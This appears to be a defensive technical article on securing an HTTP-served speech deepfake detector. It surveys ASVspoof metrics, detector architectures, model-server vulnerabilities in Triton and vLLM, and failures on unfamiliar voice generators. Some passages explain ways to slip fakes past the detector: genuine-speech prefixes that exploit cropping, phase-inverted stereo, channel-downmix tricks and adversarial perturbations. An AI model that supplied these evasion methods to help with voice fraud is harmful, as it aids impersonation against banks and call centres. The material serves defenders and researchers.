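# Security of a speech classifier served over HTTP: attack surfaces, spoofed and adversarial audio, and defences

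## How a spoof detector works and how it is served over HTTP

A spoof detector is a classifier that takes a recording of speech and estimates whether it is genuine or fake. Research on these detectors grew out of speaker verification, which banks and call centres use to recognise customers by voice, so the literature often calls a detector a countermeasure. A company can run a detector on its own machines or serve it over HTTP, the request-and-response protocol of the web. A program then sends audio to a web address, called the endpoint, and receives the model's answer. Most of the security problems arise because anyone who can send a request also chooses the audio the model processes.

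### What the detector decides

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that began in 2015. Research teams build detectors, and the organisers score them on fakes the teams have not seen before. *ASVspoof 2021* (Delgado, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the rule book of the fourth edition, defines bona fide speech as the recording of a live person "without any modification". In practice, the challenge uses the term more loosely, for a real person's speech that has gone through only ordinary recording and transmission. It still labels recordings bona fide after sending them through telephone codecs, which compress speech and so modify it.

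Spoofed speech has three main sources. Text-to-speech generates a voice from written words, voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's, and replay plays a recording of the victim to the system's microphone. Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, also list human mimicry but set it aside because speaker verification handles it.

Speaker verification itself is a different task. It compares a recording with the stored voiceprint of an enrolled person, whereas a spoof detector has no enrolled person to compare with. Speech recognition, different again, turns speech into text. Kassis and Hengartner describe a strict bank login that runs all three on the same recording. The system prompts the caller with a random phrase *t*, receives a recording *x*, and accepts the caller only if

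verifier(*x*, claimed identity) ∧ detector(*x*) ∧ recogniser(*x*, *t*)

where ∧ means "and". A stranger speaking live passes the detector and fails the verifier. A good clone of the customer's voice is likely to pass the verifier, because matching the voiceprint is what a clone is for. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, measured this with a standard verifier: its error rate was about 5% when it separated enrolled speakers from other people, and much higher when the impostors were spoofed.

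### One request in order

Suppose a customer-service platform uses the detector to check a nine-second voice message, a stereo MP3 at 44.1 kHz (44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second in each channel). The platform's program sends the file to the endpoint with a credential, typically a secret key. The service checks the credential, and perhaps whether the caller has used up an allowance. If a check fails, the service returns an error message and the request never reaches the model. Otherwise, the service receives the upload, and a decoder unpacks the compressed MP3 into a series of numbers. The decoder is general-purpose software that involves no machine learning. For this message, it produces 9 × 44,100 × 2 = 793,800 numbers.

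The detectors described below work on one channel at 16 kHz, the rate at which ASVspoof distributes its audio. The service averages the two channels and resamples the result, which leaves 144,000 samples. A 16 kHz signal can represent frequencies only up to 8 kHz, so anything higher in the original is lost before the model runs. Resampling a telephone call recorded at 8 kHz doubles the number of samples but cannot restore anything above 4 kHz.

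The next step is to cut the recording to a fixed length. The two baseline detectors of ASVspoof 5 take exactly four seconds, or 64,000 samples. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) uses 64,600 samples, cropping longer recordings and lengthening shorter ones by concatenation. If the service crops the nine-second message to 64,000 samples, the other five seconds do not affect the verdict, unless the service runs the model on several windows and combines the results. The main detector in *From Scores to Evidence* (September 2026) still uses four-second, 16 kHz preprocessing.

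The model turns these samples into a single score. In ASVspoof's convention, a higher score means that the recording is more likely bona fide. The service compares the score *s* with a threshold τ and labels the recording bona fide if *s* ≥ τ and spoofed otherwise, a rule that Kayhan and Yan (2026) give in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*. The response contains the verdict and, if the operator chooses, the score. Including the score gives honest customers a measure of confidence, but it also lets an attacker see whether the last attempt came closer to passing as bona fide than the one before.

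### Detector designs

In older detectors, a front end reduces the audio to hand-designed features, and a separate classifier uses them to decide whether the speech is bona fide or spoofed. Linear-frequency cepstral coefficients are a common choice of features. To compute them, the front end splits the recording into short frames, measures the energy in evenly spaced frequency bands, takes logarithms and compresses the result into a few coefficients per frame. A simple classifier uses two Gaussian mixture models, which describe how the coefficients are distributed, with one fitted to bona fide speech and the other to spoofed speech. The score is the difference between the log-likelihoods that the two models assign to the recording. As Kayhan and Yan note, the weakness is the fixed front end. If the chosen features do not capture the trace that a synthesiser leaves, the classifier has little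 evidence of spoofing.

Raw-waveform networks do not use hand-designed features. RawNet2 passes the waveform through a bank of band-pass filters, six blocks of convolutional layers, and a recurrent layer that condenses the whole clip into one vector. The last layers compute the score from that vector. *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2* (2020) kept the filters fixed instead of learning them because the training data contained only six spoofing attacks.

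AASIST (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) starts from a similar encoder but arranges its output as two graphs, one with nodes for frequency regions and the other with nodes for moments in time. Attention layers learn how much weight to give each pair of nodes, within a graph and across the two, so the network can pick up artefacts that span both time and frequency. Two branches do this in parallel, an element-wise maximum keeps the stronger response, and a final layer produces one output for bona fide and one for spoofed. The model has only 297,000 parameters, and a lighter variant with 85,000 fits in 332 kilobytes.

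The third family uses a much larger, pretrained model as its front end. Tak and colleagues replaced AASIST's filters with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that has about 300 million parameters and was pretrained on speech in 128 languages. Pretraining needs no labels or spoofed recordings. It hides parts of the speech representation and trains the network to pick the right content for each gap from among distractors. The pretrained network outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Tak and colleagues then trained this front end and AASIST together on labelled bona fide and spoofed recordings. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), the results paper of the latest challenge, reports that wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, WavLM, dominated the leading entries wherever the rules allowed outside models. The top teams also combined the scores of two to six detectors.

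Tak and colleagues ran their experiments on a single consumer graphics card and released the code, so an attacker can build a fair imitation of a commercial detector without access to the original.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector can fail in two ways. A missed fake is spoofed speech that it accepts as genuine; a false alarm is genuine speech that it flags as spoofed. Take ten invented recordings. The five bona fide ones score 0.97, 0.91, 0.84, 0.58 and 0.42, and the five spoofed ones score 0.66, 0.37, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.05. The errors depend on where the operator puts the threshold:

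| Threshold | Missed fakes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.7 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

At 0.5 the two rates are equal, so this detector's equal error rate is 20%. Real detectors do far better on familiar test data. AASIST averaged 1.13% over three training runs on the 2019 challenge set, with 0.83% in the best run. The ASVspoof papers reverse the terms because they treat bona fide speech as the thing to detect. In those papers, a "miss" is a genuine recording that the system rejects, and a "false alarm" is a fake that it accepts.

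The equal error rate is convenient for ranking systems but a poor guide to running one. Finding the threshold at which the two error rates are equal requires knowing which recordings are fake. An operator doesn't know that, has to set the threshold beforehand, and will seldom want the two errors to be equally frequent. Delgado and colleagues kept the measure only as a legacy metric, noting that international standards on biometric testing deprecate it.

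A detector can rank recordings well and still make bad decisions, as the winner of one ASVspoof 5 category shows. The organisers had set a threshold in advance by assuming that 5% of recordings are spoofed and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine speaker. For scores that express log-likelihood ratios, these assumptions put the threshold at −ln(0.95 / (10 × 0.05)), or about −0.64. The winning system separated bona fide from spoofed speech better than any rival, but its scores ran from 0 to 1, so a service using that threshold would have accepted every recording as genuine. The problem was the scale of the scores rather than the network, and Wang and colleagues corrected most of it with a one-line conversion.

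### When fakes are rare

Even with a well-placed threshold, most alarms can be false if the base rate, the share of fakes in the traffic, is low. Suppose a call centre receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are fake, and its detector misses 2% of fakes and flags 1% of genuine calls. It catches 98 fakes but also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine calls. Only about 9% of its 1,097 alarms are correct, so an employee who follows up every alarm will check about ten genuine callers for each fake found.

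If 5% of calls were fake, the share the ASVspoof organisers assume, the same detector would catch 4,900 fakes and raise 950 false alarms, so about 84% of its alarms would be right. The evaluation data for the challenge's detection task are even less like a call centre's calls, since roughly four in five recordings are spoofed. This does not distort the two error rates, because each is calculated within a single class, but an operator cannot learn from a benchmark how often an alarm will be right. In the call centre with 100 fakes, cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would make about half the alarms right. Raising the catch rate from 98% to 100% instead would barely change the share of alarms that are right.

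### What hangs on the verdict

The harm from each error depends on how the detector's verdict is used. In a voice login, a missed fake can open an account, while a false alarm sends a customer to another form of identification. In call screening, the verdict serves as a warning to a person. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, describe two frauds that deceived human listeners rather than a voice login. In 2019, a cloned voice of a German chief executive persuaded an energy executive in Britain to transfer €220,000, and in 2024, a video call with synthetic colleagues cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. A social media platform may label or remove a clip based on a score, in which case a false alarm can lead to someone's genuine speech being marked as fake or taken down.

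Evaluating evidence is the most awkward use of a detector, because an attacker may want the opposite error, where genuine speech is labelled fake. A politician caught on tape, for example, benefits if a detector calls the recording fake. A court or newsroom would also want reasons, which a single score does not provide. *From Scores to Evidence* tries to provide some by storing several component measurements beside the final score. Its combined score was less accurate than a plain WavLM detector on the same recordings, with an equal error rate of 8.43% against 6.71%, and the study does not claim that its record would hold up in a real audit.

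### Who the attacker is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that describes an attacker by goal, capability and knowledge. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), distinguishes three goals: making the service unavailable, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information, such as details of the model or its training data.

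An attacker may have any of six capabilities: control over the training data, the training labels, the model's parameters, the source code or the data submitted for testing, and query access, which means being able to submit inputs and read the answers. Someone with only an account on the endpoint has the last two. The other four are available to insiders, suppliers and anyone who has already broken into the machine.

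A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its insides and uses the same interface as everyone else. Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks by what the interface returns. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence, and decision-based attacks have only its verdict. Grey-box attackers fall between white-box and black-box, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. Because so many detectors are based on a few published designs, an outsider who has read the literature is probably closer to a grey-box attacker than a black-box one.

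Researchers often give the attacker white-box access, as Kayhan and Yan do, to test a defence against the worst case. Kassis and Hengartner instead assume an attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject", has seconds to respond, and is locked out after a handful of failures. Those limits fit a bank, but not a detection service that sells queries by the thousand, where a patient customer can keep trying. Real attackers also do not always need sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 pages for which the model's output was uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation against the model.

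### Three kinds of hostile input

An attacker can upload a file that breaks the decoder or other ordinary code around the model. The file need not contain speech, and the classifier's accuracy offers no protection because the harm occurs before the classifier produces a score. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform to conventional cybersecurity, which is sensible for a taxonomy of machine learning but omits a part of the service that any caller can reach.

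An upload can also be a fake that the model fails to detect. The file is valid and every step of the request works as intended, but the score is too high, perhaps because the voice generator is newer than the training data. The sender does not need to know that a detector exists.

An attacker can also take a fake that the detector catches, add an adversarial perturbation, and upload the result. The perturbation is a change that lifts the fake's score over the threshold but is small enough to leave the speech usable. Kamel and colleagues find that perturbations often fail when a loudspeaker plays them across a room. Over HTTP, the endpoint receives the file exactly as the attacker saved it, so only the service's own decoding, resampling and cropping can alter the perturbation before it reaches the model.

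Some attacks are hard to class as either unrecognised fakes or altered ones. Kassis and Hengartner's attack applies fixed signal-processing steps to cloned speech to remove cues that detectors generally rely on, without computing anything from a particular model. Its purpose places it with altered audio, but it needs no more access to the target detector than an ordinary fake does. ASVspoof 5 separates the two categories by design. Seven of its 16 evaluation attacks are existing fakes with an adversarial filter added, so the organisers can compare the same voice generator with and without the filter.

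## The parts of the service an outsider can reach

The attack surface of a service is every part that an outsider can reach or influence. In a spoof detector served over HTTP, it includes the model and the software that checks credentials, receives or downloads files, and decodes them. An attacker can exploit a flaw in that software without knowing anything about speech or machine learning.

The best-documented flaws are in model servers, the programs that load a trained model and answer requests for it. Most of the cases below come from two of them. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server runs many kinds of models and could host a spoof detector unmodified. vLLM is an open-source server for large language models, some of which accept audio, images or video. It is less suited to hosting a detector, but its audio code performs many of the same steps. Each publicly known flaw has a CVE number, which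 identifies it in an international catalogue, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10.

### Authentication and management ports

A server without authentication answers anyone who finds its address. Some model servers lack authentication because their developers expect another program to receive requests first. According to OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, Intel's model server has no access restrictions or encryption on its endpoints, and operators have to secure them through the network. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* likewise treats its Triton server as a component inside a trusted network. In that setup, a gateway receives requests from the internet, checks credentials and encrypts traffic, and Triton handles only the requests that the gateway lets through.

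Even a server that checks credentials may have a flaw that lets attackers bypass the check. In its *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 19 May 2026, NVIDIA told Triton users to install release r26.03, which fixed eight flaws. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026), NVIDIA described the worst of them as an authentication bypass that works over the network without an account. It scored the flaw 9.8 and listed code execution and data tampering as possible results. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw the next day, but judged that attackers could automate an attack.

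Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server (May 2026)* (2026) lists the other seven. One is a second, less severe authentication bypass. Three let someone without an account disrupt the server, two through malformed file paths and one through a number too large for the space reserved for it. The last three require an account and are in Triton's backend for DALI, an NVIDIA library that decodes and prepares media. The worst of these makes the server read past the memory it should, and NVIDIA's own entry for it, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24213*, mentions possible code execution. A detector that decodes its audio elsewhere can leave out the DALI backend.

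A gateway would have kept non-customers away from Triton, but anyone can become a customer. The gateway should therefore forward only requests for the one route that customers need, and build each forwarded request itself instead of passing on the original. Updating Triton is still the dependable remedy, because NVIDIA's entry does not describe the request that triggers the worst bypass and an operator cannot assume that these restrictions would have stopped it.

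A single update protects a Triton server only briefly, however. NVIDIA had already fixed five other Triton flaws in r26.02, as heise online's *AI Tools* reported. Another authentication bypass followed in July, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) scores at 6.5. A flaw that lets a stranger exhaust the server's resources followed in August, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47628* (2026) scores it at 7.5. By September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) was warning about versions up to 26.06. An operator who installed r26.03 in May and then stopped updating had a server with known flaws again within four months.

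Model servers also have functions meant only for the operator, such as loading models, changing log settings and reporting statistics. Triton publishes usage metrics by default. It loads new models while running only if the operator enables this, and NVIDIA warns that enabling it can let an attacker run arbitrary code, because a model can contain code. These functions belong on a separate port that only the operator's network can reach. Triton can also require a shared secret for chosen groups of functions, which helps if someone exposes the port by mistake.

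### Small uploads that fill the memory

Audio compresses well, so a small upload can become a very large array of samples. A detector that works at 16 kHz typically stores each sample as a 32-bit float, which takes four bytes. One hour of mono audio then needs

3,600 × 16,000 × 4 = 230,400,000 bytes

or about 230 MB, however small the compressed file was. At 6 kilobits per second, a very low rate that still carries speech, the same hour is a 2.7 MB upload. A hundred simultaneous requests would send 270 MB and need about 23 GB of memory. The peak can be higher still, because the service decodes a file before averaging its channels and resampling it. An hour of 44.1 kHz stereo occupies 1.27 GB at that stage.

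vLLM had this problem in its speech-to-text endpoint. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3404* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, describes a 25 MB file in the Opus format, the largest that the server accepted by default. It held about 8.7 hours of audio. Decoding it produced 5.7 GB of samples, and copying these into one continuous array raised the peak to about 14.9 GB, all from one valid request. vLLM did have a 30-second limit on clips, but applied it only after decoding the whole file. A spoof detector that decodes everything and then crops to four seconds makes the same mistake.

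A service can also check the size of an upload too late. Versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 of vLLM read the entire upload into memory before comparing its size with the 25 MB limit, according to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution. A safer service counts bytes as they arrive and closes the connection at the limit. It also counts samples as the decoder produces them and stops at a maximum length. It cannot rely on the duration in the file's header, because the attacker may have falsified it. With a cap of 60 seconds, even 48 kHz stereo takes 23 MB per request, so a hundred requests need 2.3 GB.

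Attackers can also occupy all of a service's workers, the processes that handle requests. Suppose a service has eight workers, each handling one request at a time, and an ordinary request takes a fifth of a second. The service can answer 40 requests a second. Eight requests that take a minute each will block it for a minute, and an attacker can keep it blocked by sending eight more every minute. Long files and uploads that arrive a few bytes at a time can both do this.

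The usual protection is a time limit on every stage, a cap on simultaneous requests, and a fixed-length queue that rejects new requests when full. *API 04:2023 — Unlimited Resource Consumption* also recommends limiting the memory and processor time of each container, the packaged environment in which a program runs. An overloaded process then fails without bringing down the whole machine. Per-caller quotas make it harder to overload the service. Purification and other extra processing before the model occupy a worker for longer on every request, so an attacker needs fewer requests to overload the service.

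### Fetching audio from a caller's link

Some services accept a link to a recording instead of the recording. The server that downloads the audio is inside the operator's network, so it may be able to reach machines that the caller cannot. In server-side request forgery, an attacker supplies an internal address, such as that of an administration page or a cloud service that issues credentials. Even if the endpoint never returns the downloaded content, differences in error messages or response times can show the attacker which internal addresses exist.

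vLLM's developers needed several attempts to close this hole. At first, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-6242* (2025) records, the server fetched media without adequate limits on which hosts it could contact. The developers added a check on the host name, but the checking code and the downloading code used different libraries to interpret the address. The libraries treated backslashes differently, so an attacker could write an address that passed the check and led somewhere else, a flaw described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026). Averlon's *CVE-2026-25960* covers the next round, in which the repaired check again used a different library from one of the download functions. Version 0.17.0 fixed that.

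A service that takes only uploads avoids the problem. If customers need links, the service should interpret the address once, pass the result to the downloader, allow only listed hosts and refuse redirects to other addresses. A firewall should also stop the downloader from contacting internal machines. NVIDIA recommends outbound restrictions of this kind to limit the damage when validation fails, and the vLLM history suggests it sometimes will.

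### A decoder flaw and a leaked address

Media decoders are a frequent source of serious flaws. They interpret complicated formats at high speed, and many are written in C or C++, where a mistake about size can make a program write outside the memory reserved for it. CVE-2026-22778, which vLLM's developers disclosed on 2 February 2026, combined a mistake of this kind with a careless error message.

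When a caller sent vLLM an invalid image, the image library produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the caller. Operating systems place parts of a program at random locations in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory normally does not know which address to target. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the leak reduced the number of possible guesses from 4 billion to about 8.

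The attacker could then send a link to a video. vLLM downloaded the video and passed it to OpenCV, an image and video library that came with its own copy of the FFmpeg media decoders. FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also store video frames, could write past the end of its buffer into neighbouring memory. The attacker could use this overflow and the leaked address to run commands on the server.

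According to GitHub's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), the vLLM project's own advisory, a default installation required no credentials. Turning on API keys did not help, because one route processed the request before checking the key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* scores the flaw at 9.8 and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* suggested switching off the video model until an update was possible. Version 0.14.1 removed the addresses from error messages and included a fixed version of OpenCV.

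The full chain needs a video model, so a vLLM server offering only audio or text models was safe from it. OX Security's article gives only one figure for scale, more than 3 million downloads a month, which does not measure how many servers were running or how many handled video. The case matters for a speech service because FFmpeg also decodes many audio formats, and an audio endpoint passes it files from strangers in much the same way.

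### Containing the decoder

An operator can limit what an attacker gains from a decoder flaw, even one not yet discovered. The main method is to run the decoder in an isolated process, separate from the web server and the model. This process receives the uploaded bytes and returns an array of samples. It has no network access, credentials or administrator rights, and can write only to a small temporary folder. The operating system stops it if it exceeds its memory or time limit.

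If an attacker takes over this process, there is little in it to steal and no direct route to other machines. The attacker can still choose which samples the process returns, and could pass genuine speech to the model when the uploaded file contains a fake. The service would then label the fake file bona fide. If the process stays alive for the next request, the attacker might also read or replace another customer's audio. Starting a new process for each file prevents that but adds a short delay. A flaw in the operating system could still let the attacker escape, so patching remains necessary.

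Accepting only a few formats reduces the amount of code a stranger can reach. A service for voice messages might need only WAV, FLAC, MP3 and Opus. It should identify the format from the file's contents, since anyone can change the extension, and use a decoder built without the other formats. In the vLLM case, a build without JPEG 2000 would not have contained the faulty code.

Patching is harder because libraries often bundle copies of other libraries. Red Hat traces the vLLM attack to CVE-2025-9951, an already catalogued flaw in FFmpeg's JPEG 2000 decoder. An operator who updated only the machine's main copy of FFmpeg would still have had the vulnerable copy inside OpenCV. The inventory of software to patch has to include these bundled copies.

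Error messages should be generic. The caller needs to know that the file was too long or in the wrong format, but not the decoder's version, its internal error message or the folder where the service stores uploads. The service can write those details to a private log and give the caller a random reference number, which support staff can use to find the entry.

### Model files that carry code

An attacker can also reach the service through the model the operator installs. Many detectors start from a pretrained network such as wav2vec 2.0, which developers usually download from a public site such as Hugging Face. Some formats for sharing models can hold program code as well as numbers. In Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save models, that code can run as soon as a program loads the file.

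Safety settings have not always prevented this. In versions of vLLM before 0.22.0, one security check relied on a type of statement that Python skips in optimised mode. NVD records that a malicious Hugging Face model could then run code on the server. Cybersecurity Help's *Two vulnerabilities in vLLM* (2026) describes CVE-2026-27893, in which the files for two model families allowed code from model repositories even when the operator had told vLLM to refuse it. Both attacks require the operator to load the malicious model, so an ordinary request to the endpoint is not enough.

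Operators can store models in a format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors, and keep a cryptographic hash of the model file they tested, so that the server can refuse any file with a different hash. NVIDIA warns that Triton does not sandbox model code, so the code can do whatever the process running it can do. Running the server without administrator rights and with read-only access to its models limits the harm such code can do.

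### When the model and the listener receive different audio

The link filters in vLLM failed because two programs parsed the same address differently. A model and a human listener can likewise interpret the same audio differently, even when all the software runs as written.

CVE-2026-34760 is a mismatch in downmixing, the step that turns several audio channels into one. vLLM used Librosa, a Python audio library that by default takes the plain average of all channels. The international standard, ITU-R BS.775-4, gives the channels different weights. Many consumer devices also ignore the low-frequency effects channel, which is meant for a subwoofer. Take a six-channel file with speech *s* in the front left and right channels, another signal *n* in the low-frequency channel, and silence in the rest. Someone listening on such a device hears only *s*, but the model receives

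(*s* + *s* + *n*) / 6 = *s*/3 + *n*/6

At equal loudness, *n* reaches the model with half the amplitude of the speech, and the attacker can make it louder. For a spoof detector, the risk is that a listener hears a clean fake while the model scores a mixture. In the advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-34760* (2026), vLLM's developers warn that such files could deceive voice authentication, get prohibited content past moderation or spoil transcriptions, but they give no measurements. OSV's *CVE-2026-34760* (2026) rates the severity 5.9, or medium. Version 0.18.0 fixed the flaw, which dated back to 0.5.5.

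A service that follows the standard can still miss speech in ordinary stereo. If every sample in the right channel is the negative of the one in the left, the average is zero, so a listener with headphones hears speech while the model receives silence. A service for voice messages can refuse files with more than two channels, score left and right separately, and keep the lower score. This doubles the work and gives genuine speech two chances to cause a false alarm. If a person will listen to the recording afterwards, the service can instead convert it to mono, score that version and pass on only that version, so that the listener hears the same mix the model scored. This does not suit the evaluation of evidence, where the original file matters.

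Cropping can also create a mismatch. If a detector reads only the first four seconds of a file, anyone can start with four seconds of genuine speech and continue with a cloned voice. The sender only has to guess where the detector stops, and doesn't need to perturb the audio or have access to the model.

Running the model on consecutive four-second windows covers the whole file, but the service then has to combine the scores. Suppose a one-minute clip has 14 genuine windows that score 0.9 and one fake window that scores 0.1. The average is about 0.85, so the clip would pass at a threshold of 0.5. Using the lowest score would catch the fake, but a genuine clip would then fail if any of its 15 windows scored too low. If each genuine window had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the service would flag about 14% of genuine one-minute clips. The real figure would probably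 be lower, because windows from one recording share a speaker and a microphone, so their errors tend to coincide. The operator still has to set the threshold using whole clips, since a threshold that suits single windows will produce too many false alarms.

Fifteen windows also take about 15 times as much computation as one, which is another reason to limit file length. A service that analyses only part of a recording should include the start and end times of that part in its response, so that customers do not apply the verdict to the rest.

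### Checking against the OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, maintains a list of the ten most critical risks for application programming interfaces (APIs). The table gives the ten names from the 2023 edition, as Palo Alto Networks lists them, with an example of each for a speech detector.

| OWASP risk | Example in a speech detection service |
|---|---|
| Broken object level authorization | A customer changes the number in a web address and opens another customer's recording |
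| Broken authentication | A request gets past the credential check |
| Broken object property level authorization | A caller adds a hidden field to a request and changes the threshold |
| Unrestricted resource consumption | A small file decodes to several gigabytes |
| Broken function level authorization | An ordinary customer loads or removes a model |
| Unrestricted access to sensitive business flows | A program submits fakes automatically until one passes |
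| Server-side request forgery | The server downloads from an internal address |
| Security misconfiguration | The metrics port is open to the internet |
| Improper inventory management | An old endpoint still runs with an outdated decoder |
| Unsafe consumption of APIs | The service trusts files from an outside conversion service without checking them |

Poor inventory management is an easily overlooked risk in machine learning. Customers build software around a particular version of a detector, so an operator may keep the old version running after releasing a new one. An attacker can then attack whichever is weaker. Each old version needs the same patches as the current one and a scheduled shutdown date.

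The list covers interfaces in general. It has no entry for memory errors in decoders, model files that contain code, or differences between what the model and the listener receive, so an operator could address all ten risks and still have these problems.

### Stored recordings

If the service keeps the audio it receives, the stored recordings become a target. A voice recording is biometric data that can help identify the speaker, who cannot change their voice as they would a password. Recordings can also be used to clone a voice, so a leak from a service that detects fakes could help someone make new ones. Copies accumulate in places not meant for archiving audio, including the decoder's temporary files, request logs, crash reports and backups.

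The safest default is to delete the recording and any temporary copies as soon as the service returns its verdict. For later disputes, the service can keep a cryptographic hash of the file, the score, the threshold and the model version. If the customer still has the file, the hash can show that it is the one the service scored.

Some operators will want to keep recordings to investigate errors or to train the next model on fakes that the current one missed. They should tell customers, keep only what they need and set a date for deletion. They should also encrypt the recordings and store them on a separate system, where the web server can add files but cannot read them back. An attacker who took over the web server could then copy audio as it passed through, but not the stored recordings.

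## Fakes the detector does not recognise

A well-secured server can still return the wrong verdict on a valid file. In a spoofing attack, the attacker submits fake speech without tailoring it to the classifier, so they need only a voice generator or a recording of the victim.

### Kinds of fake

Text-to-speech lets the attacker choose every word. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) reports that the most common research approach is now zero-shot cloning, in which a trained system imitates a new speaker from a short sample without retraining. Systems that do need training also take little time or money. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists an open-source one, GPT-SoVITS, which learns a voice in about ten minutes from two minutes of speech or less. The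 commercial service ElevenLabs costs about $0.73 per speaker.

Voice conversion needs a recording of someone else speaking the words. King notes that voice conversion methods have steadily converged with those of text-to-speech, and some systems now do both.

A replay attack plays back a recording of the speaker's real voice. Any evidence of the fake comes from the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone that picks up the playback, so a detector trained only on synthetic voices is unlikely to catch it.

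Speech-editing systems can produce partly faked recordings by changing some of the words, filling a gap or continuing a sentence past the point where the speaker stopped, while leaving the rest of the recording unchanged. A half-second edit leaves seven-eighths of a four-second window genuine, so a single score for the whole window may still be high even if the edit reverses the meaning of the sentence.

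### Presentation and injection

An attacker can deliver any of these fakes by presentation, which means playing the audio to a microphone, or by injection, which means inserting a file or digital stream directly into the system. ASVspoof calls these settings physical access and logical access, respectively, and *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that the 2021 challenge gave each its own track. However, *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), a study of telephone banking, uses "presented" for both loudspeaker playback and direct injection into a call.

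The default attack on an HTTP endpoint is injection, in which the attacker sends fake audio directly to the service instead of playing it into a microphone. Nothing in the bytes that the endpoint receives proves that a microphone has just recorded them. A company can write an app that only records live speech, but the attacker controls the phone and may be able to send the same request from another program. The fake then reaches the service without the echo and distortion that a loudspeaker and a room would have added.

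Injection also makes replay harder to detect. An attacker who has a genuine recording of the customer can upload the file without playing it through a loudspeaker. The audio is genuine, so a detector that classifies it as genuine is correct. The random phrase in the bank login described earlier protects against this attack, because an old recording is unlikely to contain it. A voice clone can speak any phrase, so the login depends on the detector to stop clones.

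### Traces of familiar generators

A detector learns from labelled examples in which the fakes come from a limited number of generators, and generators of different designs leave different traces. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares MeloTTS, a small generator that tends to leave periodic patterns at high frequencies, with Maya1, which is built on a language model. Maya1 predicts a sequence of codes from a fixed set, and a decoder turns them into sound, so its traces come from rounding speech to the nearest available code. A network trained on the patterns MeloTTS leaves may not respond to the traces Maya1 leaves.

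Singh and colleagues tested several detectors on 12,000 fakes from three generators and found that success against one design did not carry over to another. A detector built on the speech recogniser Whisper did badly on language-model speech. One that combined several layers of a pretrained speech model did well on language-model speech but poorly on MeloTTS. The researchers work for UncovAI, which sells its own detector and reports near-perfect results for it on all three generators.

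Hong and colleagues tested how well a detector recognises fakes from generators it was not trained on. They used the design that Tak and colleagues introduced, a pretrained speech model feeding AASIST, and trained it on Mandarin speech and fakes from three open-source generators. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers with the same generators, and 24.84% on a set of 326 clips with fakes from eight other generators. That set contains only 169 fakes, so the second figure could be off by six or seven percentage points, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

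The same detector had error rates of only 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets from ASVspoof 2021, and it had not been trained on those generators either, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain its failures. Hong and colleagues suggest that the detector had learned narrow cues, such as breaks in phase, that older generators share with the ones in its training data. Many of its failures were on diffusion models, which build speech by gradually removing noise and produce more natural rhythm, phase and breathing. *AUDDT*, a toolkit for testing detectors on many datasets, similarly found that a widely used detector was highly accurate on conventional fakes but much less accurate on diffusion-based ones.

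*VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight pretrained detectors on recent speech generators without retraining them, and also found a substantial loss of accuracy. But a machine detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) lost little accuracy, scoring 95.5% on 13 kinds of attack in 2021 and 94.5% on 138 kinds in 2026. It stayed above 84% for every family of generators. The human listeners in the 2026 test recognised only 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the genuine clips.

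Training data accounts for some of these differences. *DeepFense*, a framework for comparing detectors, found that changing the final classifier had a negligible effect, while changing the training set had a large one. Detectors trained on the CodecFake dataset transferred well to other fakes, but those trained on the ADD23 dataset failed badly.

### Silence as an accidental cue

Detectors can also learn differences that have nothing to do with synthesis. If the genuine clips in a training set start with a pause and the fakes start on the first word, the length of the pause is enough to tell them apart. The detector will score well on any test set with the same quirk.

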